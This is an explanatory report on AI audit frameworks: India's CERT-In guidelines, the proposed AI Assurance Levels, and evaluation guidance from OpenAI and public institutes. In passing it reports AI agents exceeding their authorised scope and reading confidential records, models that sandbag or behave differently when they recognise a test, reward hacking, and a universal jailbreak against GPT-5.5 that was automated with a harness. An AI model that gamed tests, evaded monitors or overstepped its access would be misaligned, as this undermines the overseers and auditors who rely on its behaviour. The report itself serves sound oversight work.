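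A figure in a ledger stays the same each time an auditor looks at it, but an AI model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. If a model refuses a particular request 98 per cent of the time, an auditor who tries once will probably record a refusal, while an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Brown acknowledges that the profession hasn't settled how many attempts are enough, or what counts as a material error in a system like this. One small mistake among thousands of entries in a company's accounts rarely matters, but a single answer containing complete instructions for making a virus more contagious might matter a great deal.

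Some groups are trying to supply the missing content. Desai describes a joint offering from AICPA, the US accountants' body, and the AI assurance company AIUC. It combines an accountant's examination of a company's controls with a certificate for AI agents that involves quarterly technical tests. She also complains that the White House accord signed in September 2026 calls for outside auditors without defining who qualifies, a question accountants and certifiers already have rules for.

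ISAE 3000 is more open than the ISO standards. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, which maintains it, publishes drafts for public comment, and the final text is free to read.

### India's guidelines for security auditors

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) published its AI Security Auditing Guidelines on November 4, 2026. The 107-page document covers AI that organisations develop, buy or use in India, and foreign services with Indian users. Mint names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples.

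The guidelines sort AI systems into four tiers of criticality. *CERT-In's AI Security Auditing Guidelines* (2026), a Legal 500 article by a seller of compliance software, explains that an organisation scores each system from one to four on eight factors, such as the severity of possible harm, the system's autonomy and how easily someone could reverse the damage. The organisation must score the risk before any safeguards, so installing a filter doesn't lower a system's tier. Some features raise the tier whatever the total score, such as the lack of a reliable way to stop the system or return it to a safe state.

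| Tier | Main audit requirements |
|---|---|
| Low | Self-assessment or a basic internal review |
| Moderate | Independent audit at least once a year by a firm on CERT-In's list |
| High | Independent audit by a listed firm, security testing and a fuller assessment of risks and effects |
| Critical | Independent audit by a listed firm, continuous monitoring and a yearly exercise in which testers attack the system |

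Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* reports that an organisation needs a fresh audit within three months if auditors find two or more critical problems or give an unsatisfactory opinion. Organisations must also keep a list of the models, datasets, prompts and tools behind each system in use.

The audits cover nine subject areas, including governance, data, fairness, security and human oversight. Published accounts differ on how many apply to the lowest risk tier. Aryan (2026), in *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms*, reports that all nine apply at every risk level. The Quint's opinion piece *CERT-In's AI Audit Rules Need Teeth* says that only governance and security apply to low-risk systems.

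Mint reports that these requirements, though worded like law, legally bind only the auditors on CERT-In's list and not the companies that build AI. An official told the newspaper that the guidelines "are for auditors to use" when they examine a large company's AI systems. Even the auditors' obligation could be more explicit, since Legal 500 points out that the document has no start date and no statement of legal authority. CERT-In's general audit guidelines of July 2025 do state their legal authority, and they expressly bind both listed auditors and the organisations they cover. They already include audits of AI systems, and Mondaq's *Strengthening India's Cyber Defence* notes that they forbid making an auditor's pay depend on the result. Separate CERT-In rules already require companies to report serious security incidents within six hours and keep logs for 180 days.

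The organisation rates its own systems first, which creates a loophole like New York's, where a tool fell outside the law if the employer gave its score too little weight. If an auditor rates a system higher, the higher rating prevails. But The Quint observes that an outside auditor may never examine a system that its owner rates as low risk. Auditors could also be in short supply. The government counted 237 listed firms in March 2026, and CERT-In has not disclosed how many have the AI expertise that high-risk audits need.

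Auditors have even less access when a company uses someone else's model. An auditor can inspect the permissions a bank gives an AI agent and test whether staff can interrupt it, but the bank usually can't show the auditor the inside of a model it rents from a foreign developer. The Quint recommends contracts that secure audit rights and prompt warnings of incidents. It cites a CERT-In advisory from October 2026, which described AI agents that exceeded their authorised scope during evaluations and read confidential records at Indian organisations. The organisations learned of the intrusions only because the model providers disclosed them.

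A working group at CERT-In drafted the guidelines, and the agency published them in full. The document names the Reserve Bank of India and the regulators for securities, insurance and telecoms as intended users, but it sets no separate rules for their sectors. Any of these regulators could require the companies it supervises to follow the guidelines, which would create a legal duty that the document itself doesn't clearly impose.

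## The AI Assurance Levels proposed in January 2026

ISAE 3000 has two levels of assurance, limited and reasonable. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed four levels for frontier developers, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs). AAL-1 is its version of limited assurance, and AAL-2 corresponds to reasonable assurance. AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 the audit's conclusions would hold even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

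A level describes how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is. An auditor could examine a developer at AAL-3 and conclude, with high confidence, that its safeguards are poor.

### AVERI, the institute behind the paper

Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI for seven years as a policy researcher and adviser, and left in October 2024. He then co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a US non-profit that launched publicly in January 2026, on the day the paper came out. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage says the aim is to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. The paper lists 48 authors from dozens of organisations, but presents only Brundage as endorsing every claim.

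Kahn (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. The funders include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, the non-profits Halcyon Futures and Fathom, the former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston, and the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI risks. Some current and former employees of frontier developers have also donated, but no executives have. Brundage writes that no donor provides most of the money. He discloses that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered AVERI free credits for their models.

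AIUC supports the proposal, but two of its staff co-wrote the paper. AIUC would also benefit if people accepted the paper's argument that insurers should help drive demand for audits, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

AVERI does not plan to become an audit firm. Brundage told Kahn that it is a think tank and is "not trying to get all the Fortune 500 companies as customers". He expects accounting firms, testing laboratories and start-ups to do the audits. This division is sensible, since an institute that lobbied for compulsory audits while selling them would have a conflict of interest. The division is incomplete, because AVERI intends to run some pilot audits with companies to show that audits can work.

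### Why audit the company and not only the model

Suppose an auditor tests a developer's chatbot and finds that it reliably refuses dangerous biology requests. The finding may be correct and still give a false picture of the developer. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part of a company as if it represented the whole. They describe four ways it can happen:

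- The developer has other models. It may be running research versions, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with far wider permissions than the public chatbot.
- Someone changes the settings. The model stays the same, but the developer gives it a new tool or loosens a filter, and the auditor's result no longer applies.
- Safe parts combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out as an agent, when the task arrives as a series of harmless-looking steps.
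- The developer protects the product but not the weights. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen.

To avoid these errors, the paper recommends that auditors assess models and their surrounding systems, computing hardware, and governance together. Hardware matters because training a model takes many chips, so a developer that cannot account for its chips may be running models that nobody has assessed. Governance covers who can stop a release, who investigates incidents, and whether staff feel able to object.

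The paper's account of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, is a good argument for including governance, because it describes problems that testing only the parts would not have revealed. Boeing's own employees certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts on behalf of the US regulator. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of those employees reported "undue pressure" from managers and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

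Auditors have much less practice at this kind of assessment. As of January 2026, Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. They say researchers still need to work out how to combine evidence about models, hardware and people into one judgement about a company.

### What an audit should cover

The paper names four areas of risk:

- Intentional misuse, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon.
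- Unintended behaviour, such as an agent that permanently deletes important files, or a model that pursues goals its developer never intended.
- Information security, including theft of the weights, theft of customers' data and sabotage of a model.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that develop as people interact with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

To check the list, the researchers compared it with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI. The four areas covered every entry except those that involved only minor harm or did not involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars. This suggests that the list covers familiar harms, but a record of past incidents can't show whether it covers disasters that have not happened yet. The list deliberately leaves out gradual changes to society,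 such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

The paper then sets out eight principles for audits.

| Principle | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Scope of risks | Auditors check the company's claims in the four areas and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice |
| Organisational perspective | Auditors relate each finding about a model to the company as a whole |
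| Levels of assurance | Each report states how much confidence its conclusions deserve |
| Access | Auditors see enough for the level they are working at, under secure conditions, and the company cannot watch their tests |
| Continuous monitoring | Auditors review culture and governance once or twice a year, look again after major releases or incidents, and use automatic checks for anything that changes daily |
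| Independent experts | Lead auditors hold no shares in the company, disclose their conflicts of interest and observe a gap when moving between industry and auditing |
| Rigour | Auditors follow a standard process but choose their own tests, and record enough for another auditor to repeat the work |
| Clarity | Reports give the scope, level, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations, and the public gets at least a fair summary |

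Some of these demands are stricter than current practice in AI. For example, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it. A favourable conclusion should also lapse once its assumptions fail, such as when the company replaces the model or changes its safety settings. But people in the field have not agreed on how large a change should require another review.

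Like ISAE 3000, the principles do not include a pass mark, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted, sufficiently detailed set of criteria for frontier AI. Two auditors working at the same level could therefore disagree about the same safeguards.

### The four levels

Each level adds to the access and evidence of the one before it, and leaves less for the auditor to take on trust.

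| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of one system, with its written reasoning visible and filters on or off; a few internal documents | Some internal information about key systems; safety documents, computing records and past incidents; interviews across departments | Full access to every model; any record, system or relevant employee | Everything in AAL-3, plus physical inspections at short notice |
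| Evidence | The auditor's own tests; company documents; interviews with key staff | Repeats of some company tests; harder attacks; checks that customers get the model the auditor tested | Automatic monitoring of models and computing use; review of major decisions as they happen | Logs that reveal tampering; checks built into the chips; surprise inspections by several independent teams |
| Taken on trust | Most of what the company says | That the areas sampled are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has an evasion method unknown to the people who designed the checks |
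| Confidence earned | No glaring problems in the system examined | The auditor would probably have caught carelessness in the areas examined | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | The conclusion holds even against a well-funded company determined to cheat |

AAL-1 reveals little about a company as a whole, unless the company does almost nothing besides develop the system being assessed. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other professions would not call this work an audit, but they include it because it provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

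At the other end, the idea of AAL-4 comes from arms control, where countries need to verify each other's conduct without trusting each other. Its proposers think it might one day be necessary for an agreement between the US and China on AI safety.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The second group might, for example, consist of companies that have, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the best at the time. The paper does not recommend AAL-3 or AAL-4 for anyone yet, but it calls for the leading companies to start pilots. Its proposals apply only in part to developers that publish their model weights, and it doesn't discuss companies that only use someone else's model.

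In January 2026, the researchers considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and most outside assessments were one-off. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-2026, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. They marked both 2027 dates as uncertain.

### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer claims that "this model is not used internally without monitoring". Its staff use the model through 200 internal tools, and each tool is supposed to send a monitoring program a record of what the model does. The program alerts a security team if, for instance, the model tries to copy confidential files. Outsiders cannot test the developer's claim by using the public product.

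Before starting, the auditor has to settle what the claim means. "Internally" might include a researcher trying out a half-trained checkpoint. "Monitoring" could mean that someone reads the alerts promptly, or only that the program stores them.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the company's description of the monitoring, interviews the person in charge and obtains a signed statement that all 200 tools are connected to it. The auditor can conclude that the arrangement is plausible and that nothing in the documents contradicts the claim. But if one team had built a tool without monitoring, the auditor would have little chance of finding out.

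At AAL-2, the auditor could pick 20 of the 200 tools at random, compare each tool's activity with the monitoring program's records, and ask its users how it works in practice. If ten of the 200 tools were unmonitored, the sample would have about a 66 per cent chance of including at least one. If only one were unmonitored, the chance would be 10 per cent. An AAL-2 audit is therefore reasonably good at detecting widespread carelessness, but it could easily miss a single tool that someone wanted to hide. The auditor can conclude that the monitoring worked as described for the tools examined.

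At AAL-3, the auditor no longer has to rely on the company's list of 200 tools. Running a model takes computing power, so the auditor can compare all the work the company's chips did with the work the monitoring program recorded, and ask about any difference. The auditor also gets an alert if someone later disconnects a tool. The auditor could then conclude that all internal use above an agreed size passed through the monitoring throughout the period. This still assumes that nobody has tampered with the records of what the chips did.

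An AAL-4 auditor would also test that assumption. The chips would produce signed records that the company could not alter without detection, separate teams would inspect the data centres without warning, and employees could earn a reward for reporting hidden computing. The auditor could then conclude that the claim was true even if the company had tried hard to evade the checks.

### Lessons from the Volkswagen case

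A company can build a product that cheats on its tests, as Volkswagen did when it sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and changed the engine's settings in response. The Environmental Law Institute's *When Cars Lie* explains that this was relatively easy because the test procedures were well known, and warns that such deceit can go unnoticed for years across hundreds of thousands of vehicles.

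The scandal embarrassed company raters as well as car testers. Fortune (2015) reported that a leading index of sustainable companies dropped Volkswagen shortly after the news broke. A researcher at a firm that studies such ratings admitted that the data behind them "can be gamed".

An AI developer could use the same trick by recognising an auditor's account and sending its requests to a more cautious model. One defence is to test through ordinary customer accounts, as an inspector might measure a car's exhaust on the road instead of in the laboratory. An AAL-2 auditor would also compare statistical patterns in answers from the audited model and the one customers use, to check that the two models are the same.

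Neither defence works if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because the auditor and the customers would be using the same model. Volkswagen's software followed rules that people had written, but a model could learn this behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Employees might then sign a false statement in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want AAL-2 auditors to look inside models for signs of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), but the methods for detecting it this way are still immature.

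According to the paper, an AAL-1 audit cannot detect any intentional concealment, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving them. A company could also do something dangerous that leaves almost no trace, such as switching off one safety feature or carrying the weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule this out, an auditor needs to know that the company has withheld nothing important, so AAL-3 and AAL-4 require much more access.

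### Techniques that auditors still lack

The paper describes AAL-3 as very difficult at the time of writing and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several of the techniques they depend on exist only as research or small trials:

- Proof of training would let a company show what its chips had been computing, so that an auditor could rule out a large hidden training run. Nobody can yet do this reliably for frontier models.
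- Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical certificates that a statement about a model is true, which reveal nothing else about the model. Researchers are working on them for properties such as fairness, but they need too much computing for practical use at scale.
- Confidential testing keeps the auditor's questions secret from the company and the company's model secret from the auditor. The non-profit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.
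- Fingerprinting would reveal changes to a model from its answers alone. Researchers don't yet know how well it detects changed weights, and they have done little work on detecting changes to filters or to the model's standing instructions.

The researchers also suggest simpler methods that companies could use sooner. Carefully vetted auditors could work inside a company with the same access as its employees. Government inspectors do this at large US banks and nuclear plants, and evaluators are due to do it at Anthropic and OpenAI under commitments from September 2026. Companies could also pay rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues think such methods could support AAL-3 pilots now, but doubt that all of them would work at a larger scale, partly because vetting people takes so much effort.

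### Why companies might agree to audits

No law requires an audit at a particular AAL, so the paper relies heavily on market pressure, including from customers. A hospital that wants to use a frontier model, for example, can do little to check the developer's safety claims, and it would be wasteful for a thousand hospitals to try separately when one good audit could serve them all. The audit could also help a hospital defend itself in court by showing that it took reasonable care in choosing the model.

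The case for insurers depends on the value of information. Suppose an insurer covers two developers. One is careful and causes $2 million of insured losses in an average year, while the other is careless and causes $10 million. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it has to charge each at least $6 million to break even. The careful developer may decide that this is a bad deal and cancel, which leaves the insurer with only the careless one and forces the price up to $10 million. An audit that identified the careful developer could cut its premium by up to $4 million, so it would gladly pay $500,000 for one. (These figures are invented, but economists have long known about the problem, which they call adverse selection.)

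Insurers could also offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, as AIUC has proposed. Businesses would then have a financial reason to choose audited models, and developers would have a reason to supply them.

Kahn points out that firms investing billions of dollars in AI companies may also want to know about hidden risks. OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and shareholders might sue a listed developer that had skipped safety audits if an accident then made its share price fall sharply.

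In January 2026 this was mostly a prediction about what these groups would do, but some insurers were excluding AI-related harm from their policies, which left them no reason to ask for audits of that risk. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to approve such exclusions, because a business that knew it lacked cover could buy a specialised policy from an insurer that would care about audits.

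The paper also acknowledges that insurance suits everyday problems with AI products better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. For example, an insurer can estimate the cost of faulty refund advice, but has no record of losses from a pandemic started with a model's help. Customers have no influence over a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which doesn't prioritise selling products. Market pressure is therefore weakest for the dangers that would justify the highest assurance levels. The paper recommends that governments require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and treats a wider legal requirement as a possible backstop.

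### Cost, secrecy, shortages and false confidence

The researchers loosely estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year, which is still a small amount for a company raising billions. The researchers expect automation to reduce these costs, although auditors may need to spend more on computing as the risks grow.

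It could be a serious burden for a start-up, and the paper admits that some might give up on launching a product. Few start-ups train frontier models, but the paper's definition of a developer also includes companies that significantly extend someone else's model, for example by giving it important new tools, so the recommended AAL-1 minimum could apply to quite small companies. If audits are voluntary, companies that pay for them may also fall behind rivals that don't, which is one reason the researchers want all frontier companies to take part.

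Developers also worry that an auditor who works for several of them could carry secrets from one to another, even by accident. Besides on-site work and confidentiality agreements, the paper suggests giving auditors company laptops and dividing the most sensitive information among them. Lawyers and accountants already use similar arrangements when one company considers buying another. But dividing the information makes it harder for any one auditor to understand the whole company, which is the reason for auditing at this level. Under the paper's proposal, the lead auditor would combine the information, so at least one person outside the company would still need to know a great deal.

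Qualified auditors are also scarce. The researchers estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide assess the safety of frontier AI full time for outside organisations, and developers can hire them away with much higher salaries. When Kahn raised the shortage, Brundage proposed "dream teams" that combine staff from an audit firm, a cybersecurity company and a safety non-profit, perhaps with an academic. The researchers add that universities could supply many more people, who would need some extra training. They concede that auditors could not cope if every frontier developer asked for the highest level now, but think auditors could probably cover the lower levels.

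False confidence is harder to deal with. The public tends to believe a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Auditors can also lose their independence. Arthur Andersen, for example, earned more from consulting for Enron ($27 million) than from auditing it ($25 million) before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues hope that stating the assurance level and its limits in each report will prevent misunderstandings. They also want a non-profit body, working to government-approved standards, to inspect auditors and withdraw the credentials of bad ones. Finally, they want research into ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the companies being audited.

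Stating a level helps only if the level means the same thing in every report, but the paper calls its definitions preliminary sketches. The proposed body does not exist yet, so an auditor could interview a few people, repeat one of the company's tests and call the result AAL-2. A reader who knew the definitions might notice, but a customer who saw "AAL-2 audited" in an advertisement probably would not.

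### Audits at a stated level

The clearest example of an audit that has been assigned a level is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. METR examined Anthropic's methods, test results and descriptions of safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first AAL-1 audits, but METR did the work before they published the scale and did not state a level in its report. Three METR employees also co-wrote the paper that proposed the scale. Still, the label marks a change from METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which METR refused to call an audit.

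In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, still recommended that Google DeepMind establish an independent audit. It also found it unclear whether anyone inside the company could halt a release without its executives' agreement, which is one of the first things an auditor of the whole organisation would need to find out.

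## Guidance on running and reporting tests, from developers and public institutes

The AI Assurance Levels don't tell an auditor how to word a prompt, how many attempts to give the model or how to score the answers. These choices can change a result enough to reverse its meaning. Three documents published between August 2025 and July 2026 offer guidance on them:

- The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, describes how its members use outside testers.
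- OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers how to design those tests and what to report.
- The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, written by a group of public institutes, is a step-by-step guide for outside evaluators.

All three are mainly about evaluations, not full audits.

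### How two evaluators can disagree about one model

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can't do the work of a skilled hacker. Two evaluators test it on the same 100 puzzles, each with a hidden password the model must find. They agree in advance that a score of 50 or more would be worrying.

Evaluator A sends each puzzle once, as plain text, and counts an answer only if it matches the password exactly. Evaluator B makes four changes, one after another. (The figures are invented.)

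| Setup | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Evaluator A: plain question, no tools, one attempt, exact match | 20 |
| The scorer also accepts the right password inside a longer sentence | 26 |
| The prompt explains that the exercise is authorised, so the model refuses less often | 32 |
| The model can write and run code | 50 |
| Evaluator B: five attempts at each puzzle, and one success is enough | 69 |

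The last change allows five attempts at each puzzle instead of one. Once the model can run code, it always solves 30 of the puzzles, solves another 40 about half the time, and never solves the other 30. With one attempt at each puzzle, it scores 30 + 20 = 50. With five attempts, its chance of solving each of the middle 40 at least once is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97 per cent, so its score rises to 69. If Evaluator B had required success on all five attempts, the same runs would have given a score of 31.

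Evaluator A reports a score of 20 and Evaluator B reports 69, and both are correct. A measured what someone gets by pasting in a question and giving up if the model fails, while B measured what a persistent attacker gets. The stricter rule that produced 31 would suit a company deciding whether it can rely on the model for its own security work. If both evaluators reported only that they used 100 hacking puzzles, a reader would not know why the scores differed.

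### Three jobs for outside testers

The Frontier Model Forum groups outside assessments by what they are for.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work, and is close to verification. In one of the Forum's examples, a developer reports that its model falls just below a threshold for dangerous ability in AI research, and an outsider reruns those tests. The outsider may find a coding error, or find that a small change in the prompt raises the score. An outsider can also confirm results without running anything, for instance by judging whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum concedes that exact replication is often difficult, because it may require the original prompts and scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model.

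For robustness, outsiders test the same safety claim with their own methods. METR, for example, has its own tasks that measure how well models can do AI research unaided. Other testers attack the safeguards, perhaps by writing a chemical's name in an unusual notation that a filter might miss. The Forum adds that a developer's own employees could do some of this work if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. Tests by employees might be useful, but they are first-party under the ISO/IEC definitions.

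Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks. For example, a biosecurity specialist might design a test for the company to use internally. The Forum acknowledges that this serves to add skills or staff more than to evaluate safety claims. A developer could therefore truthfully announce that it had worked with third-party experts on biological risks even if none of them had checked its conclusions.

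The Forum's conditions on access favour the developer. Assessors should get the minimum information they need, while the developer protects its training data and model weights. Assessors must also show that they can keep information confidential before they receive any. The access they need depends on the test. A replication requires the model and the original test documents, while an open-ended test may benefit from a version with limited safety training. People attacking the safeguards need those safeguards switched on and a list of known weaknesses, so that they don't waste time rediscovering them.

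Brundage and colleagues would count an unjustified refusal of access against the company. The Forum has no such rule, and does not explain what happens when the developer and the outsider disagree about what access is necessary. Developers also decide when to bring in outsiders and how deeply to involve them. The Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, but the developer's own tests usually establish how far away the model is, so an outsider might want to check that claim first.

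### What OpenAI asks of a test

OpenAI's playbook is much more specific about methods. It focuses on the harness, the software that lets a model carry out a task, including its prompts, tools, memory and retry rules. In OpenAI's cyber exercises, GPT-5.5 performed better when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model didn't lose track of it. A tester whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

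The right harness depends on the claim being tested. To find out what a model can do, OpenAI recommends using the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably build. It cites a cyber evaluation in which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI wants evaluators to report a score like this as a lower bound on the model's ability.

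It also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. If a model completes a cyberattack in 2 per cent of attempts, and each attempt costs $20, a success costs about $1,000 on average. A criminal gang might consider that a low price, so the success rate alone could make the model seem safer than it is.

To compare models, evaluators should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and choose the harness or set of harnesses in advance. METR, for example, tests the length of tasks that models can complete. When it moved these tests to new software and added tasks, it re-evaluated models under the new setup so that readers wouldn't mistake a change in the measurement for a change in the models.

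Evaluators testing safeguards should attack as strongly as the relevant adversary could. UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, meaning one pattern of attack that works on many different requests. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically throughout a conversation. The harness obtained forbidden answers across the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A tester who only typed in prompts could have missed how serious the weakness was. OpenAI also warns that testing with an unrealistically large budget can exaggerate a risk. This is reasonable, but people can still disagree about how large a budget an attacker could have.

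The playbook then asks evaluators to check for five things that can make a score misleading:

- Reward hacking, where the model gets credit through a shortcut. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. After it discounted the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about six.
- Refusals, which can hide an ability that the model has.
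- Contamination, where the model saw the answers in training or can look them up during the test.
- Broken problems, such as a puzzle with a missing file that nobody could solve.
- Sandbagging, where the model deliberately does badly.

The results of these checks can be hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but it might have done so because it thought it was being watched. In 52 per cent of these samples, its written reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none of the control samples.

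OpenAI wants reports to state the claim, the kind of tasks, the exact system and its safeguards, the budget, the methods used to bring out the model's abilities, and the results of the validity checks. With this information, a reader of the two hacking reports would quickly see where the scores of 20 and 69 came from. The playbook leaves open how outsiders should test a model's tendencies, such as whether it would deceive its users given the chance.

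### When the company under test proposes the method

OpenAI's advice on harnesses isn't neutral, since strong test setups produce high scores and high scores help it sell its models. It asks evaluators to run at least a baseline test of its models' capabilities in Codex, and suggests the open-source version as a shared harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. OpenAI built Codex for its own models, so a rival's model might do worse in it for reasons unrelated to ability.

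But a developer may have to add safeguards or delay a release if its model scores high on a test of dangerous abilities, so advice to test harder for those abilities works against OpenAI's commercial interests. Some of the playbook's examples, including the universal jailbreak, are also unflattering to OpenAI. Both points are evidence that the advice is sound, though OpenAI chose the examples.

Evaluators could test the objection by running each company's model in its developer's harness, in a rival's and in one that no developer built, then publishing all the scores. If the models ranked in roughly the same order each time, the choice of Codex would matter little. If OpenAI's models did best only in Codex, readers would know to discount that comparison.

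Evaluators would also need the final say on budgets and on which successes to disqualify. METR's decisions about reward hacking cut its estimate for GPT-5.4 by more than half, so whoever makes such decisions strongly influences the result. Shared control of the tests would help too. The forum post *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that companies could hand their private tests to third parties, who would run them on a wider range of models. This would make the results public while keeping the questions secret.

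None of this guidance would make the evaluator independent. OpenAI's playbook has no rules on who chooses the evaluator, who pays, how long the test lasts or who approves the report. Evaluators have written their own conditions on these points.

### The public institutes' guide

The International Network's first best-practice guide comes from institutions that don't sell models. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the guide around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The Network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. They set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed it.

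The guide is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, and is narrower than OpenAI's playbook. It covers automated tests in which the evaluator uses questions someone else wrote and software or another AI model scores the answers. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most problems specific to testing AI agents, and the interpretation of results. An auditor checking for biological or cyber risks would therefore need other guidance too. UK AISI says the members will next work on further practices, especially for agents.

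The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science sets out these steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** Evaluators decide why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure. "Cyber ability" is too vague, but "finding known flaws in web software" might do.

2. **Choose the tests.** They read some of the questions, check that the difficulty is suitable, and consider whether the model saw the questions in training.

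3. **Design the protocol.** They settle the prompts, settings and scoring. The scoring should be the same for every model, but the prompts can differ if the aim is to see each model at its best.

4. **Bring out the model's abilities.** They experiment with prompts and settings, using different questions from those that will produce the final score.

5. **Write the code.** They label each version, so that anyone can trace a result to the code that produced it.

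6. **Run the test.** They start with a small trial, and keep full records of the model's answers, the judge's decisions and every setting.

7. **Look for faults.** They read transcripts for cheating, misunderstood instructions, and signs that the model recognised a test. They also check that the company hosting the model hasn't supplied a degraded version.

The Network calls mixing up the two sets of questions in step 4 one of the most common and consequential mistakes. An evaluator who tries 50 prompts on the same questions and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. With 100 questions, the evaluator might use three to explore, 72 to refine the prompts, and 25 for the final score. If the model answers 20 of those 25 correctly, it scores 80 per cent, but with so few questions the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61 to 91 per cent. The Network treats these proportions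 as a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions wouldn't need to use most of them to refine prompts.

### What to publish and what to withhold

The guide recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and document their choices, but it has no separate step for writing the report and gives little advice on secrecy. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post by Canada's AI Safety Institute on the website of the country's innovation department (ISED), covers much of what is missing. It recommends openness by default and reports that state the purpose, method, model settings, uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest.

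Its example of uncertainty shows why a score alone isn't enough. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent. The interval for a model that answers 87 correctly overlaps with this one so much that the difference in scores could easily be due to chance.

ISED advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material, attack methods that would help criminals, and enough of the test questions to stop developers from training on them. What they withhold should depend on the reader. After a test of whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests, for example, the public report could give the refusal rate, explain how experts wrote and checked the questions, and include a few harmless examples. A government institute with a good reason to see the questions could receive them securely. The developer could receive the jailbreaks that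 worked so it can fix them.

Evaluators have a reason to keep some test questions secret even from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on similar ones. According to the post, how much to withhold is an open question. Secrecy also makes results harder to reproduce, because outsiders can't run the same test. To address this, the evaluator could share the hidden questions with a second trusted evaluator, who could repeat the test without publishing them.

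### Inspect: a protocol written as software

Even a detailed written protocol leaves room for interpretation. "Give the model five attempts" doesn't specify whether the model remembers its earlier failures, for example. Shared software can settle such details, because two evaluators who run the same code with the same settings follow the same procedure. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, in 2024 as open source, so anyone can read, run or change the code. An evaluation in Inspect has four main parts:

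- The task brings together the questions, the expected answers and the other settings.
- The solver determines how the model works on each question. A simple solver sends one prompt, while a more complex one lets the model use tools repeatedly until it answers or reaches a limit.
- The scorer compares the answer with the expected one, either by matching text or by asking another model to judge it.
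- The log records the settings, the messages, the model's use of tools and the scores.

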